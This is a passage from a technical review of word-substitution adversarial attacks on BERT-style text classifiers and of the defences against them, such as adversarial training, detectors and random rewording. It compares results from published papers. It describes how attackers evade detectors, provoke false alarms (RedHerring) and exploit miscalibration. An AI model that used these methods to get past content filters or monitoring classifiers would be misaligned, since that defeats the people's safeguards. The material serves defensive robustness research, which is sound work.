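Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one that developed the RS&V detector, provide a better comparison in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*. Their detector is a BERT model trained to distinguish unaltered texts from texts altered by four attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack. When the detector flags a text, the system replaces a quarter of the words with random synonyms before the classifier labels it. The classifier was also trained on randomly reworded texts, so the rewording rarely causes errors.

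The researchers let the attacker query the defended system repeatedly and use its answers to guide the search. They report BERT's accuracy under TextFooler with adversarial training and with the complete framework. In a separate experiment, they left out the random synonyms and required TextFooler to find texts that the detector rated less than 50% likely to be adversarial. This measures how often attacks succeed undetected when the detector is the only defence.

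For undefended BERT, the accuracies in one experiment convert exactly to the success rates in the other on all four datasets, so their results can be compared. The datasets are SST-2, IMDB, MR, which contains one-sentence film reviews, and MNLI, where the classifier judges how two sentences are logically related. The figures below are all TextFooler success rates. Those for adversarial training and the complete framework are converted from accuracies, and those in the fourth column are calculated from the detector's recall on ordinary TextFooler texts.

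| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Detector, calculated from recall | Detector, attack must evade it | Complete framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 80.4% | 59.6% | 14.6% | 39.8% | 23.4% |
| SST-2 | 60.9% | 47.7% | 6.3% | 35.9% | 21.8% |
| IMDB | 86.6% | 62.9% | 14.5% | 41.9% | 3.4% |
| MNLI | 86.5% | 59.4% | 10.4% | 45.4% | 17.7% |

Even against attacks designed to evade it, the detector let through fewer attacks than adversarial training did on every dataset, by 12 to 21 percentage points. But attacks succeeded undetected about three to six times as often as the detector's recall implied. Judging by recall, it stopped nearly all attacks on SST-2, but an attacker trying to evade it succeeded on more than a third of the texts.

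The complete framework's figures are probably too optimistic for the same reason. A text that escapes the detector reaches the classifier without having any words replaced by random synonyms. On IMDB, TextFooler found such texts for 41.9% of reviews when it had to evade the detector, yet it succeeded on only 3.4% against the complete framework. Extra training may help the framework's classifier resist some of those texts. But most of the difference more likely arises because the attack on the framework was not set up to avoid the detector and received unreliable scores whenever the system reworded a flagged text.

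The adversarial training in this comparison was also fairly weak. Wang and colleagues describe it as adding adversarial examples to the training data, a method that worked much less well than FreeLB++ in the 2021 benchmark. TextFooler had a similar success rate against undefended BERT in that benchmark, but succeeded on only 51.0% of IMDB reviews against FreeLB++. The detector's 41.9% would still be lower, but by 9 points instead of 21. The gap is wider for BERT-Attack on IMDB, which succeeded 18.2% of the time against the detector and about 57% against FreeLB++. The benchmark set its own limits on the attacker, so these comparisons between papers are only rough.

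Adversarial training added fewer errors on unaltered text than the detector did. The detector's results for TextFooler imply that it flagged 3.0% of unaltered texts on IMDB, 4.2% on MR, 8.8% on SST-2 and 13.4% on MNLI. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 points. If stopped attacks count as harmless, the detector alone would make fewer errors overall than adversarial training once attackers had targeted about 12% of texts on IMDB or 15% on MR. On SST-2 and MNLI, that share would have to exceed 40%. When attacks are rare, adversarial training makes fewer errors on all four datasets, even though it stops fewer attacks.

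### What a detector adds to an adversarially trained classifier

Members of the same research group had already built a system that uses both defences. Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, call it ADFAR. A single BERT network produces two outputs, one for the text's label and one for whether an attacker has altered it, and training minimizes the sum of the two losses:

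loss = loss(label) + loss(altered or not).

The training set contains original texts, TextFooler versions of them and randomly reworded copies of both. When ADFAR flags a text, it replaces about 30% of the words, starting with the rare ones, with synonyms drawn at random from a list of common words. It then runs the network on the reworded text and returns the new label.

Bao, Wang and Zhao added the parts of their system one at a time and attacked each version with TextFooler. The version in the third row of the table rewords every text it receives, while the version in the last row rewords only the texts its detector selects.

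| Version | MR, clean | MR, under attack | SST-2, clean | SST-2, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 86.2% | 16.9% | 93.1% | 39.8% |
| With adversarial training | 85.6% | 34.6% | 92.6% | 48.8% |
| With random rewording as well | 85.0% | 72.8% | 90.6% | 82.6% |
| With the detector as well | 86.6% | 66.0% | 92.3% | 73.8% |

Most of the robustness comes from the rewording, which roughly doubled accuracy under attack on MR. Adding the detector made the system less robust, because any altered text it missed reached the classifier without being reworded. But most ordinary texts weren't reworded either, so clean accuracy recovered by 1.6 points on MR and 1.7 on SST-2.

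On these figures, the version with the detector labels more texts correctly overall if attackers target fewer than about 19% of texts on MR or 16% on SST-2. Above those shares, rewording every text gives better overall accuracy. Attacks on most websites are probably rare enough to justify the detector, but its benefit is protecting ordinary users from the side effects of the other defence, rewording.

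False alarms do little harm in this design. In a separate test with equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts, ADFAR's detector had a precision of 90.1% and a recall of 84.0% on MR, which implies that it flagged about 9% of unaltered reviews. A website that rejected flagged reviews would lose all of these. ADFAR's accuracy on unaltered reviews was still slightly above that of ordinary BERT, because the network had trained on reworded texts and usually gave them the same label as before the rewording.

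Bao and colleagues' ablation didn't test a detector on an adversarially trained classifier without the rewording, so their results can't separate what detection adds to adversarial training from the effect of using it to control when random synonyms are substituted.

### A 2025 test on harmful posts

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, tested classifiers for hate speech, rumours and extremist posts. The paper calls these classifiers "detectors", but they are the victim models here. The attacker tries to reword a harmful post so that the classifier accepts it.

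Their tests include both defences on PHEME, a collection of 6,425 tweets about news events, each labelled by journalists as a rumour or not. Det&Res detects altered texts and restores them, while the adversarially trained version of BERT is trained on adversarial posts. The table also includes two methods that use a large language model on every post. LLM-puri prompts the model to clean up the text. The team's own method, LLM-SGA, prompts it for several paraphrases and averages the classifier's predictions for them and the original. The table gives attack success rates against BERT, averaged over 20 runs.

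| Defence | Word swaps (TF-adj) | Character changes (DeepWordBug) | Rephrasing (TREPAT) | Mixed changes (ExplainDrive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 56.9% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| Adversarial training | 48.7% | 50.6% | 39.7% | 63.4% |
| Det&Res | 30.2% | 31.8% | 33.5% | 41.2% |
| LLM-puri | 21.0% | 19.4% | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| LLM-SGA | 16.4% | 16.0% | 23.3% | 31.9% |

Detecting and restoring adversarial text beat adversarial training against all four attacks. For word swaps, it cut the attack success rate by 28 percentage points, compared with 10 for adversarial training. Chai and colleagues describe methods that improve the classifier as "generally more effective" than those that detect and correct inputs, but in their own results for PHEME, attacks succeeded less often against the detect-and-correct methods Det&Res and LLM-puri than against any of the eight methods that retrained a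 single BERT classifier.

LLM-SGA and LLM-puri, which rewrite every post, also did better than Det&Res. This fits the ADFAR results, where the system was more robust when it reworded every text than when it reworded only the texts it flagged. But the rewriting methods also differ, and a language model may be better at undoing an attack.

The strength of the attacks is less certain. Chai and colleagues assume that attackers know the details of the classifier, but they describe generating adversarial posts from the test set and then measuring each system's success rate. If all the systems received the same posts, the attacks were static, like those in the TextShield tests, and the figures may overstate how well both defences work.

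A second experiment clearly used the same posts for every method and tried to give each the same resources. Det&Res received adversarial training and four more classifiers besides BERT. The adversarially trained system received the same four classifiers, along with copies of each post containing random synonyms. Against ExplainDrive, an attack that was not used to train any of the systems, their recall in sorting rumours from other posts was almost equal, at 77.9% for Det&Res and 78.2% for the other system. Since both now included adversarial training, the experiment compared restoring flagged posts with averaging over randomly reworded ones. The result suggests that much of Det&Res's earlier lead came simply from altering the text being classified, which adversarial training alone does not do.

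### Whether the defences complement each other

The value of combining the defences depends on the detector's recall on attacks that have beaten the adversarially trained classifier, and none of these experiments measures that recall separately. To measure it, researchers would need to attack an adversarially trained model and run the detector on the texts that fool it.

The results from Wang and colleagues show that combining the two defences could let fewer attacks through than the detector alone, even if attacks on the adversarially trained classifier were considerably harder to detect. On IMDB, having to evade the detector prevented about 52% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against ordinary BERT, leaving a success rate of 41.9%. Adversarial training alone left a success rate of 62.9%, so the combination would do better than the detector alone if the detector prevented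 more than a third of those remaining attacks. The threshold is also about a third on MR, and about a quarter on SST-2 and MNLI.

There is some evidence that adversarial training adds little to a system that already rewords flagged texts. ADFAR includes adversarial training, while the 2022 framework trains its classifier only on original and randomly reworded texts. Their accuracies under TextFooler are nearly the same:

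| System | MR | SST-2 | IMDB | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADFAR, with adversarial training | 66.0% | 75.6% | 89.2% | 67.8% |
| 2022 framework, without it | 66.2% | 72.3% | 89.2% | 68.1% |

ADFAR leads only on SST-2, and its score there is 73.8% in the paper's other tables, which would halve the lead. The systems also differ in how they choose synonyms and in whether the detector shares a network with the classifier, so a loss from one of these differences could hide a benefit from adversarial training.

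Adversarial training doesn't seem to make a detector in the same network much worse. ADFAR's detector was right about 87% of the time on MR and 89% on SST-2, compared with 89% and 90% for the separate detector in the 2022 framework. But Bao and colleagues don't specify which classifier the altered texts in this test were meant to fool. If it was ordinary BERT, the test didn't measure how well the detector catches attacks that fool ADFAR's own classifier.

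Chai and colleagues found a clearer benefit from adversarial training in their final system, ARHOCD, which combines five classifiers with paraphrases from a language model. Removing adversarial training lowered its accuracy on attacked PHEME posts from 85.6% to 81.7% for the attacks used in that training, and from 82.9% to 79.3% for ExplainDrive. ARHOCD paraphrases every post and has no component that flags tampering, so these results support combining adversarial training with rewriting but don't show whether combining it with detection helps.

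VoteTRANS's errors suggest one way adversarial training could help a detector. VoteTRANS assumes that an unaltered text will usually keep its label when one word is replaced, but some texts do not. A classifier correctly labelled the short review "your children will be occupied for 72 minute" as negative, but 29 of 39 one-word replacements changed the label to positive. Only one of 42 replacements changed the label of the attacker's version, which used "child" and "minutes", so VoteTRANS missed it. Nguyen-Son and colleagues attribute 40.7% of the attacks that VoteTRANS missed on short film reviews to unstable originals like this one. Adversarial training aims to make the classifier's labels for such texts more stable, which would leave the attacker fewer of them to exploit, but the team did not test VoteTRANS on an adversarially trained classifier.

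## When the attacker knows about the defence

A seller of fake reviews who suspects that the second website runs a detector may keep rewording a review until it gets through. Many published detector results come from tests without this attacker. Researchers who study adversarial training usually run an adaptive test, in which the attack targets the complete defended system. Tests of detectors are usually static and use saved texts that fooled an unprotected classifier.

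Static testing of detectors is still common. In their 2026 threat model for RTD-Guard, Zhu and colleagues let the attacker query only the victim model, and all their adversarial texts came from attacks on BERT without a detector. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, criticize the same practice in image research, where in most tests the attacker knows nothing about the detector. Chai and colleagues, who work on making classifiers more robust, instead start from Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it is public.

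### What a static test measures

Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, showed that a static test, which reuses saved adversarial texts, can reveal little about how a retrained classifier withstands a new attack. They trained BERT on IMDB reviews and attacked it with TextFooler, which cut its accuracy to 3.5%. They then trained BERT twice more, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. The two new classifiers were 76.6% and 76.2% accurate on the adversarial texts saved from the first attack, but their accuracy fell to 1.6% and 2.5% when TextFooler was rerun against each of them.

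Retraining with a new random seed, which is not a defence, improved the static test result by more than 70 percentage points. Any retraining, adversarial or not, moves the decision boundary that the saved texts only just cross, so a static test can't separate robustness from this effect. BERT trained on added adversarial texts also did well in the static test, but it was only 3.1% accurate when TextFooler attacked it directly. Some papers didn't specify which test they had used, so Si and colleagues had to e-mail their authors to find out.

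Static tests are more informative for detectors. Adding a detector leaves the classifier unchanged, so the saved texts still fool the classifier, and the test measures how often the detector catches an attacker who doesn't know about it. Such attackers exist, but the result doesn't apply to attackers who do know about the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors, mainly for images, and concluded that the detectors relied on properties that were not intrinsic to adversarial examples. An attacker could therefore produce examples without those properties.

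### Attacks on FGWS and RS&V

Wang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on two detectors that restore labels. FGWS replaces rare words with common ones, and RS&V takes a vote among randomly reworded copies. In the adaptive test, the attacker could query the classifier and detector together. The table gives a convolutional network's accuracy on AG News articles. On unaltered articles, the network was 92.1% accurate without a defence and 91.3% accurate with either detector. GA is a genetic attack, PSO moves a group of candidate texts towards the best ones found so far, and HLA uses only the final label.

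| Attack | No defence | FGWS, static | FGWS, adaptive | RS&V, static | RS&V, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 37.1% | 75.8% | 45.4% | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| TextFooler | 24.8% | 77.5% | 50.7% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| GA | 43.6% | 76.2% | 48.3% | 84.1% | 83.3% |
| PSO | 36.4% | 76.2% | 42.7% | 86.8% | 84.8% |
| HLA | 41.9% | 80.0% | 50.9% | 88.1% | 89.4% |

FGWS lost most of its value when the attacker took it into account. Against PWWS, it raised accuracy by 38.7 points in the static test but by only 8.3 in the adaptive one. That means PWWS succeeded on 17% of correctly classified articles when it ignored FGWS and on 50% when it could query FGWS. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacker avoids rare words. This leaves fewer replacements to choose from, but evidently enough for many attacks to succeed.

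PWWS's success rate against RS&V rose only slightly, from 7% in the static test to 11% in the adaptive one. Wang and colleagues think RS&V's randomness makes good replacements harder to find. Each query produces new random copies of the text, so its scores vary between queries, and the attacker may mistake this variation for the effect of changing a word.

This explanation leaves open whether RS&V removes most successful attacks or only hides them from the search. The HLA result suggests that it hides some. An attacker who can query the whole system could always reuse the texts from the static test, so a better search should do at least as well as the static attack. HLA did slightly worse, although the 1.3-point difference may be chance. The SAFER defence in the 2021 benchmark is a clearer example of hiding, because TextFooler succeeded far less often when SAFER returned votes instead of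 averaged scores.

Evidence also suggests that RS&V does more than add noise. It adds up the scores of 25 copies, and in Wang and colleagues' tests its accuracy levelled off at about ten, so the remaining random variation may be small. A direct test would be to rerun the attacks with RS&V making the same random choices every time. Another would be to have the attacks average repeated queries, which reduces random variation by a factor of the square root of the number of queries. None of the five attacks averages queries in this way. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, lists the value of randomness at test time as an open question and warns that defences based on it are notoriously hard to evaluate.

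### Attacks on the residue detector

The residue detector applies a linear formula to the classifier's summary vector and has no randomness to disrupt an attacker's search. Raina and Gales trained the detector in advance, kept it fixed, and repeated their attacks, this time requiring the attacker to reject any replacement that triggered it. The resulting fooling rate directly measures how often attacks succeed undetected.

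| Dataset | Detector ignored | Detector evaded | Share of successes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.70 | 0.19 | 73% |
| Twitter | 0.77 | 0.23 | 70% |
| AG News | 0.65 | 0.16 | 75% |
| DBpedia | 0.52 | 0.14 | 73% |

In the attack on transcripts of spoken English tests, the attacker adds words to raise a candidate's grade on a scale from 0 to 6. The average gain in grade fell from 0.51 to 0.23.

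These results are better than those of the BERT-based detector in the 2022 framework, which prevented 41% to 52% of TextFooler's successes when the attacker had to evade it. But the residue detector may have faced a weaker search. Rejecting every replacement that raises an alarm rules out texts that would be flagged partway through the search but not at the end. Lapid and colleagues describe a more flexible attack on image systems, selective projected gradient descent. At each step, it works only on a goal it has not yet reached, either fooling the classifier or evading the detector. A similar search over words might find more texts that evade the residue detector, so the undetected success rate of 14% to 23% is best read as a minimum.

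### Provoking false alarms

An attacker can also make a detector raise too many alarms. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert describes a website whose moderators check every text that the detector flags. The attack adds words to a text so that the detector flags it while the classifier still labels it correctly. Moderators then waste time on these texts, and the company may stop trusting the detector or switch it off. An adversarially trained classifier raises no alarms, so a website that uses one without a detector is not exposed to this attack.

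The attack needs confidence scores from both the classifier and the detector. Like TextFooler, it finds the words that matter most to the classifier, but it keeps them and inserts a word suggested by BERT beside each one. Rusert tested it against three detectors: FGWS; WDR, which removes one word at a time; and UAPAD, which adds a fixed disturbance to the input and flags the text if the label changes. For a RoBERTa classifier, the table gives the share of texts flagged before and after the attack, calculated from the reported accuracies. Rotten Tomatoes is a collection of one-sentence film reviews.

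| Dataset | WDR | FGWS | UAPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 14.5% → 44.4% | 20.0% → 60.8% | 14.7% → 57.2% |
| IMDB | 12.5% → 24.6% | 7.9% → 78.4% | 12.6% → 34.8% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 23.3% → 84.8% | 9.2% → 85.9% | 16.8% → 63.0% |
| SST-2 | 25.7% → 95.2% | 8.9% → 68.5% | 15.8% → 66.7% |

The classifier's accuracy rose in most of these tests and fell in none. Short texts were generally the most vulnerable, probably because one extra word changes them more.

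An attacker has altered these texts, so the alarms are not strictly false. Rusert counts them as errors because the classifier's label is still right and a moderator has nothing to correct. Human annotators seem to agree with Rusert. Three annotators saw each text with the classifier's label and the detector's verdict, and judged whether an attack was under way. Their majority vote matched the detector on 87% of unaltered texts and 67% of PWWS texts, but on only 41% of RedHerring texts. The sample had only 40 texts of each kind, and the annotators often disagreed with one another.

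Rusert proposes a simple remedy of ignoring an alarm when the classifier is very confident in its label. With a confidence threshold of about 0.9, FGWS flagged 17.4% of RedHerring texts on AG News, down from 65.1%, averaged over three classifiers. Its recall on PWWS texts fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. However, PWWS was not designed to evade the threshold. The classifier already had about 98% confidence in the wrong label for the altered film review with "tough" and "silly", so the website would ignore an alarm about it. An attacker could aim for the same result by continuing to search after the label changed.

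Training the detector against the attack helped only a little. After Rusert retrained WDR on RedHerring texts and ran the attack again on Rotten Tomatoes, the share of texts it passed as unaltered rose from 11.0% to 16.4% with RoBERTa and from 4.0% to 12.4% with T5, a generative language model. Lapid and colleagues had more success on images with RADAR, which generates images that fool both the classifier and the detector, then trains only the detector on them. They report that it detects adaptive attacks significantly better on three image collections, with no loss of clean accuracy because the classifier never changes. RADAR trains the detector to resist evasion, not to avoid false alarms, so its success doesn't show that the same training would stop RedHerring.

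### Overconfident classifiers

Rerunning the attack is not always enough to test an adversarially trained classifier either. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) found that a classifier can resist standard attacks simply because its confidence scores contain too little information to guide the attack.

A classifier converts its raw scores l₁, l₂, … into confidences with the formula

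P(label c) = exp(l_c / T) ÷ Σᵢ exp(lᵢ / T),

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. Lowering T pushes the highest confidence towards 100% but never changes which label comes first. In the film review from earlier, "negative" leads "positive" by 6.89, or by 3.43 without "worst". At T = 1, removing "worst" lowers confidence from 99.9% to 96.9%, so the attacker can see that the word matters. At T = 0.1, both confidences are so close to 100% that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores them as exactly 1. The attacker sees no difference between "worst" and "the", although swapping the same two words would still change the label.

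Raina and colleagues tested this with DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes. Raising the model's confidence without changing any weights appeared to triple its accuracy under TextFooler. Some kinds of adversarial training had the same effect by accident. The researchers traced this to gradient normalization, which rescales the weight updates during training and made the classifier almost 100% confident on nearly every text, including adversarial ones. DDi, in the table below, is a form of adversarial training that includes this step.

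To check whether the robustness was real, the researchers gave the attacker the classifier's raw scores and some labelled texts. The attacker chose the temperature that made the confidences fit those labels best, searched for adversarial texts at that temperature, and submitted them to the unmodified classifier.

| Classifier | TextFooler, standard | TextFooler, recalibrated | PWWS, standard | PWWS, recalibrated |
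|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8% | – | 20.4% | – |
| Ordinary, with confidence raised | 54.4% | 17.8% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| DDi | 56.5% | 18.4% | 61.1% | 23.1% |
| PGD with gradient normalization | 58.0% | 17.7% | 64.5% | 25.2% |
| ASCC with gradient normalization | 54.3% | 15.1% | 64.0% | 23.5% |

*Accuracy under attack.*

Almost all of the apparent gain disappeared when the attacker knew about the defence. Against TextFooler, none of the three trained classifiers was more than 0.6 points better than the ordinary one, and ASCC was worse. Against PWWS, they were still about three to five points better. Texts written to fool an ordinary model also lowered the DDi classifier's accuracy, but by less than attacking it directly, so a test on a fixed set of such texts would have understated the problem.

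Overconfidence would weaken detection on a website that used both defences. If the classifier were almost certain about everything, the rule of ignoring alarms above 90% confidence would discard nearly all of them. RTD-Guard, which measures the change in confidence after it masks words, would find almost no change unless the masks changed the label.

Temperature can also produce real robustness if it is applied during training, so that it changes the weights. Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa at T = 200, which squeezes the confidences together, so training pushes the raw scores further apart to compensate. After recalibration, accuracy was 26.8% under TextFooler and 31.5% under PWWS, compared with 18.8% and 21.4% for the same training at the normal temperature. Clean accuracy fell by one point. These gains are much smaller than the illusory ones, but an attacker can't remove them by rescaling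 the scores.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Adaptive tests can only show that a particular attack failed. Tramèr offers another check by proving that a sufficiently good detector could be turned into a robust classifier. If a paper's detection results imply a classifier far more robust than anyone has built, the results are probably too optimistic.

The proof needs a way to measure how far apart two texts are. For texts of equal length, let h(x, z) be the number of positions where their words differ. This distance obeys the triangle inequality,

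h(x, z) ≤ h(x, x̂) + h(x̂, z).

At any position where x and z differ, the text x̂ can't match both, so the right-hand side counts that position at least once.

Suppose that a classifier and detector together are robust to 2k replacements on a text x with the correct label y. By Tramèr's definition, the system must give x the label y without raising an alarm. It must also give every text within 2k replacements of x either the label y or an alarm. A new classifier can use this system as follows when someone submits a text x̂:

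1. Run the system on x̂. If there is no alarm, return its label.
2. If there is an alarm, search all texts within k replacements of x̂ for one that raises no alarm, and return that text's label.
3. If there is no such text, return a random label.

This classifier labels x̂ correctly whenever the attacker has replaced at most k words of x. There are two cases.

- **The system accepts x̂.** Since x̂ is within k replacements of x, it is also within 2k. The system can only accept such a text with the label y, so the answer is correct.
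- **The system flags x̂.** The search is sure to find an acceptable text, because x itself is within k replacements of x̂ and raises no alarm. It may find a different text x′ first. By the triangle inequality, h(x, x′) ≤ h(x, x̂) + h(x̂, x′) ≤ k + k = 2k. The system accepts x′, so it must give it the label y, and the answer is again correct.

Step 3 is never used for such a text. A system that withstands any four replacements in the film review can therefore be turned into a classifier that withstands any two, including "tough" and "silly". Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect some number of errors can correct half as many.

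The classifier is slow because of the search. A 20-word review with eight substitutes per word has 12,321 versions with at most two replacements, including the original, and a computer can check them all. With at most five replacements, there are about 530 million. For a 215-word review with at most 21 replacements, the number exceeds 10⁴⁷.

Conversely, a classifier that withstands k word replacements can be turned into a slow detector of attacks that use up to 2k. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label y to a text x and to every text within k replacements of it. The detector flags any submitted text that has a differently labelled text within k replacements, so it never flags x. If the attacker makes up to 2k replacements in x, undoing half of them gives a text within k replacements of both x and the submitted text. The classifier labels this halfway text y, so if it labels the submitted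 text differently, the detector will find the disagreement and flag the submission.

This detector would serve ordinary users poorly, because its accuracy on unaltered texts equals the original classifier's accuracy under attack. If that accuracy were 51.5%, as FreeLB++ achieved on AG News, the detector would flag or mislabel about half of all unaltered articles.

### Using the proof to check published results

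Tramèr applied the first construction to 14 image detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, Tramèr used the bound

robust error ≤ false alarm rate + miss rate + classifier's ordinary error rate.

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the published results implied a classifier far more robust than the best available in 2021. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy on attacked images at a distance where the best classifier reached 30%. According to Tramèr, this is mainly because most of the papers tested only fixed attacks. Results with mathematical guarantees fitted the theory much better. One classifier was guaranteed 39% accuracy at a certain distance, and a detection system was guaranteed 37% at twice that distance.

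The same bound can be applied to RTD-Guard. On AG News, Zhu and colleagues report a recall of 97.5% for TextFooler at a false alarm rate of 10%, with a classifier that is 92.5% accurate. The rates of missed attacks, false alarms and classifier errors add up to 20%, so the system would be at least 80% accurate if no attack could do better than TextFooler did in the static test. The system could then be converted into a slow classifier that was also at least 80% accurate against half as many replacements. Among the training methods compared earlier, FreeLB++ had the best accuracy under TextFooler, at 51.5%. The tests allow different numbers of replacements, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is a good reason to test RTD-Guard against adaptive attacks.

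A gap like this is suspicious only if extra computation when labelling a text adds little robustness. Tramèr argues that this is likely for images, because research suggests that robust image classifiers are limited more by training data than by computing power. He acknowledges that nobody knows for certain. The argument seems weaker for text. RS&V also examines many versions of a submitted text before choosing a label, and random rewording was the main source of robustness in Bao and colleagues' tests. A strong detection result for text could therefore be real even if no single-pass classifier comes close to it.

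### Where synonym lists break the proof

So far, the attacker could put any word in any position. No system could be robust to that, since replacing "worst" with "best" changes the correct label. The proof still works if the vocabulary divides into separate groups of interchangeable words and each replacement comes from the same group as the original word. Real synonym lists don't form such groups, and the proof can fail in two places.

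TextFooler's synonym lists are not symmetric, because it considers only the 50 nearest neighbours of each word. The list for "worst" may include "tough" while the list for "tough" leaves out "worst", because 50 other words are closer to "tough". If the slow classifier then receives "the tough trash I have ever seen", it tries the synonyms of "tough" and never reaches the original review, so its search is no longer guaranteed to find an acceptable text. This is easy to fix by having the classifier try every word whose list includes "tough".

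The backward search may also find "strong", because it is a plausible synonym for "tough". If the system accepts "the strong trash I have ever seen" and labels it "positive", the slow classifier could return the wrong label. This would not break the system's guarantee, which covers only texts an attacker could make from the original review, because "strong" is not on the list for "worst". The step from k + k to 2k fails because the synonym lists are not transitive, so two permitted replacements in the same position may not add up to a permitted one.

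TextFooler's similarity limit allows a large drift of this kind. It accepts words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of up to about 46 degrees between their vectors. Two steps of that size in the same direction add up to about 91 degrees, which puts the similarity slightly below zero. BERT-Attack and BAE complicate this further because their candidates depend on the surrounding words and can change after each replacement.

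The proof works again if distance counts steps between synonyms instead of changed words. Two words are one step apart if either is on the other's synonym list, and the distance between two texts is the sum of the shortest routes at each position. Going from "worst" to "strong" by way of "tough" then takes two steps, and the triangle inequality holds. A system robust to 2k steps therefore yields a classifier robust to k steps.

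This requires much more of the detector, because it must also handle synonyms of synonyms, some of which no longer mean the same as the original word. A detector that covers only direct synonyms has a weaker guarantee, which the theorem doesn't turn into a robust classifier. For word-substitution attacks, Tramèr's check can therefore help identify which detection results most need an adaptive test, but it can't show that they are wrong.

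## Performance on new attacks, datasets and models

A defence can fail even when nobody is trying to evade it. A website might train its detector on PWWS attacks against long film reviews, then face BAE attacks, start accepting one-line comments or switch to another classifier. The attacker's limits may also change. For example, someone whose fake reviews must convince human readers can't use many of the clumsy substitutes that PWWS and TextFooler allow.

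### Moving a trained detector

Mosca and colleagues changed the test conditions step by step. They trained WDR, which removes one word at a time, on PWWS attacks against a DistilBERT classifier of IMDB reviews, then applied it to other settings without retraining. They tuned the frequency threshold of FGWS in the same setting used to train WDR. Conditions not listed in the second column are the same as in the first row.

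| What changed | Test setting | WDR, F1 | WDR, recall | FGWS, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | DistilBERT, IMDB, PWWS | 92.1% | 94.2% | 89.5% |
| Victim model | BERT | 92.4% | 92.5% | 89.8% |
| Victim model | LSTM | 84.1% | 86.8% | 80.0% |
| Attack | TextFooler | 94.2% | 97.3% | 86.0% |
| Attack | BAE | 88.0% | 96.3% | 65.6% |
| Dataset | AG News | 93.1% | 96.1% | 89.5% |
| Dataset | Rotten Tomatoes | 74.1% | 85.1% | 78.9% |
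| Dataset and attack | AG News, BAE | 81.0% | 95.4% | 55.8% |
| Dataset and attack | Rotten Tomatoes, BAE | 68.5% | 82.2% | 29.4% |

WDR lost at most 8 points of F1 when tested on a new attack or victim model. Moving from film reviews to news made almost no difference. On AG News, a detector trained on that dataset scored 93.6%, only half a point more than one trained on IMDB. Performance fell further when both the attack and the dataset changed. Against BAE on AG News, the detector trained on IMDB scored 81.0%, while the one trained on AG News scored 86.4%.

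The short reviews on Rotten Tomatoes caused the largest drop, mainly because WDR raised many false alarms on them. The earlier estimate of 58% for BAE assumes that the F1 of 68.5% covers only adversarial texts. If it averages the scores for altered and unaltered texts, as Mosca and colleagues' results at different thresholds suggest, the estimate falls to about 44%. FGWS had the opposite problem and missed more than four-fifths of the attacks.

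An operator could reduce WDR's false alarms by raising its threshold, and would need only a sample of unaltered short reviews to choose the new value. This would lower recall, but Mosca and colleagues don't report by how much.

### Separating the move from the difficulty of the new setting

Comparing a detector's scores on familiar and new attacks, datasets or models can be misleading, because the new ones may be harder for any detector. Tuck and Verma report that GPS, which measures how far masking a word shifts the network's representation, fell from an F1 of 90.4% to 83.9% when they trained it on TextFooler and tested it on BERT-Attack. But GPS scored 84.4% on BERT-Attack even when trained on that attack. Training on a different attack therefore accounts for half a point of the 6.5-point drop, and the rest came from BERT-Attack being harder to detect.

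The table rearranges their results. In each cell, the first F1 is for a detector trained on the test setting and the second is for a detector trained on a different one. DeepWordBug is an attack that misspells words. The sharpness detector, by Zheng and colleagues, searches for the most damaging small change in a text's embeddings.

| Tested on | Trained elsewhere on | GPS | TextShield | Sharpness detector |
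|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Yelp | 90.2% → 87.8% | 82.2% → 80.6% | 88.6% → 75.5% |
| Yelp | IMDB | 88.3% → 85.5% | 83.8% → 84.8% | 91.3% → 76.5% |
| BERT-Attack | TextFooler | 84.4% → 83.9% | 80.7% → 79.4% | 83.9% → 83.9% |
| TextFooler | BERT-Attack | 90.4% → 87.5% | 84.1% → 85.5% | 82.9% → 82.9% |
| BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | 84.4% → 64.9% | 80.7% → 72.9% | 83.9% → 83.9% |
| DeBERTa | RoBERTa | 85.2% → 82.7% | 81.3% → 82.2% | 84.1% → 75.8% |
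| RoBERTa | DeBERTa | 88.6% → 88.0% | 83.5% → 79.8% | 83.5% → 77.4% |

GPS lost less than 3 points in every row except the one where it was trained on DeepWordBug and tested on BERT-Attack. Tuck and Verma attribute that larger drop to training on a weak attack and testing on a strong one. The change from misspellings to real words can't fully explain it, because the detector trained on DeepWordBug still scored 87.5% on TextFooler, which also substitutes real words.

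The sharpness detector has the opposite weakness. A new attack did not affect its performance, but it lost 6 to 15 points on a new dataset or victim model, because its threshold is fixed while the typical sharpness of ordinary texts varies between datasets and models. This weakness is easier to fix, since an operator always has ordinary texts from the new setting but may have no examples of a new attack. The dataset changes were mild, since IMDB and Yelp both contain long reviews labelled positive or negative.

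Raina and Gales trained their residue detector on tweets with six substituted words, then tested it on a different kind of attack, which adds the same three words to the end of each tweet. Its F1 was 0.81, compared with 0.84 on substitutions. Flagging every text would score 0.67, so the detector kept about four-fifths of its advantage over that baseline. They report this result only for the Twitter dataset.

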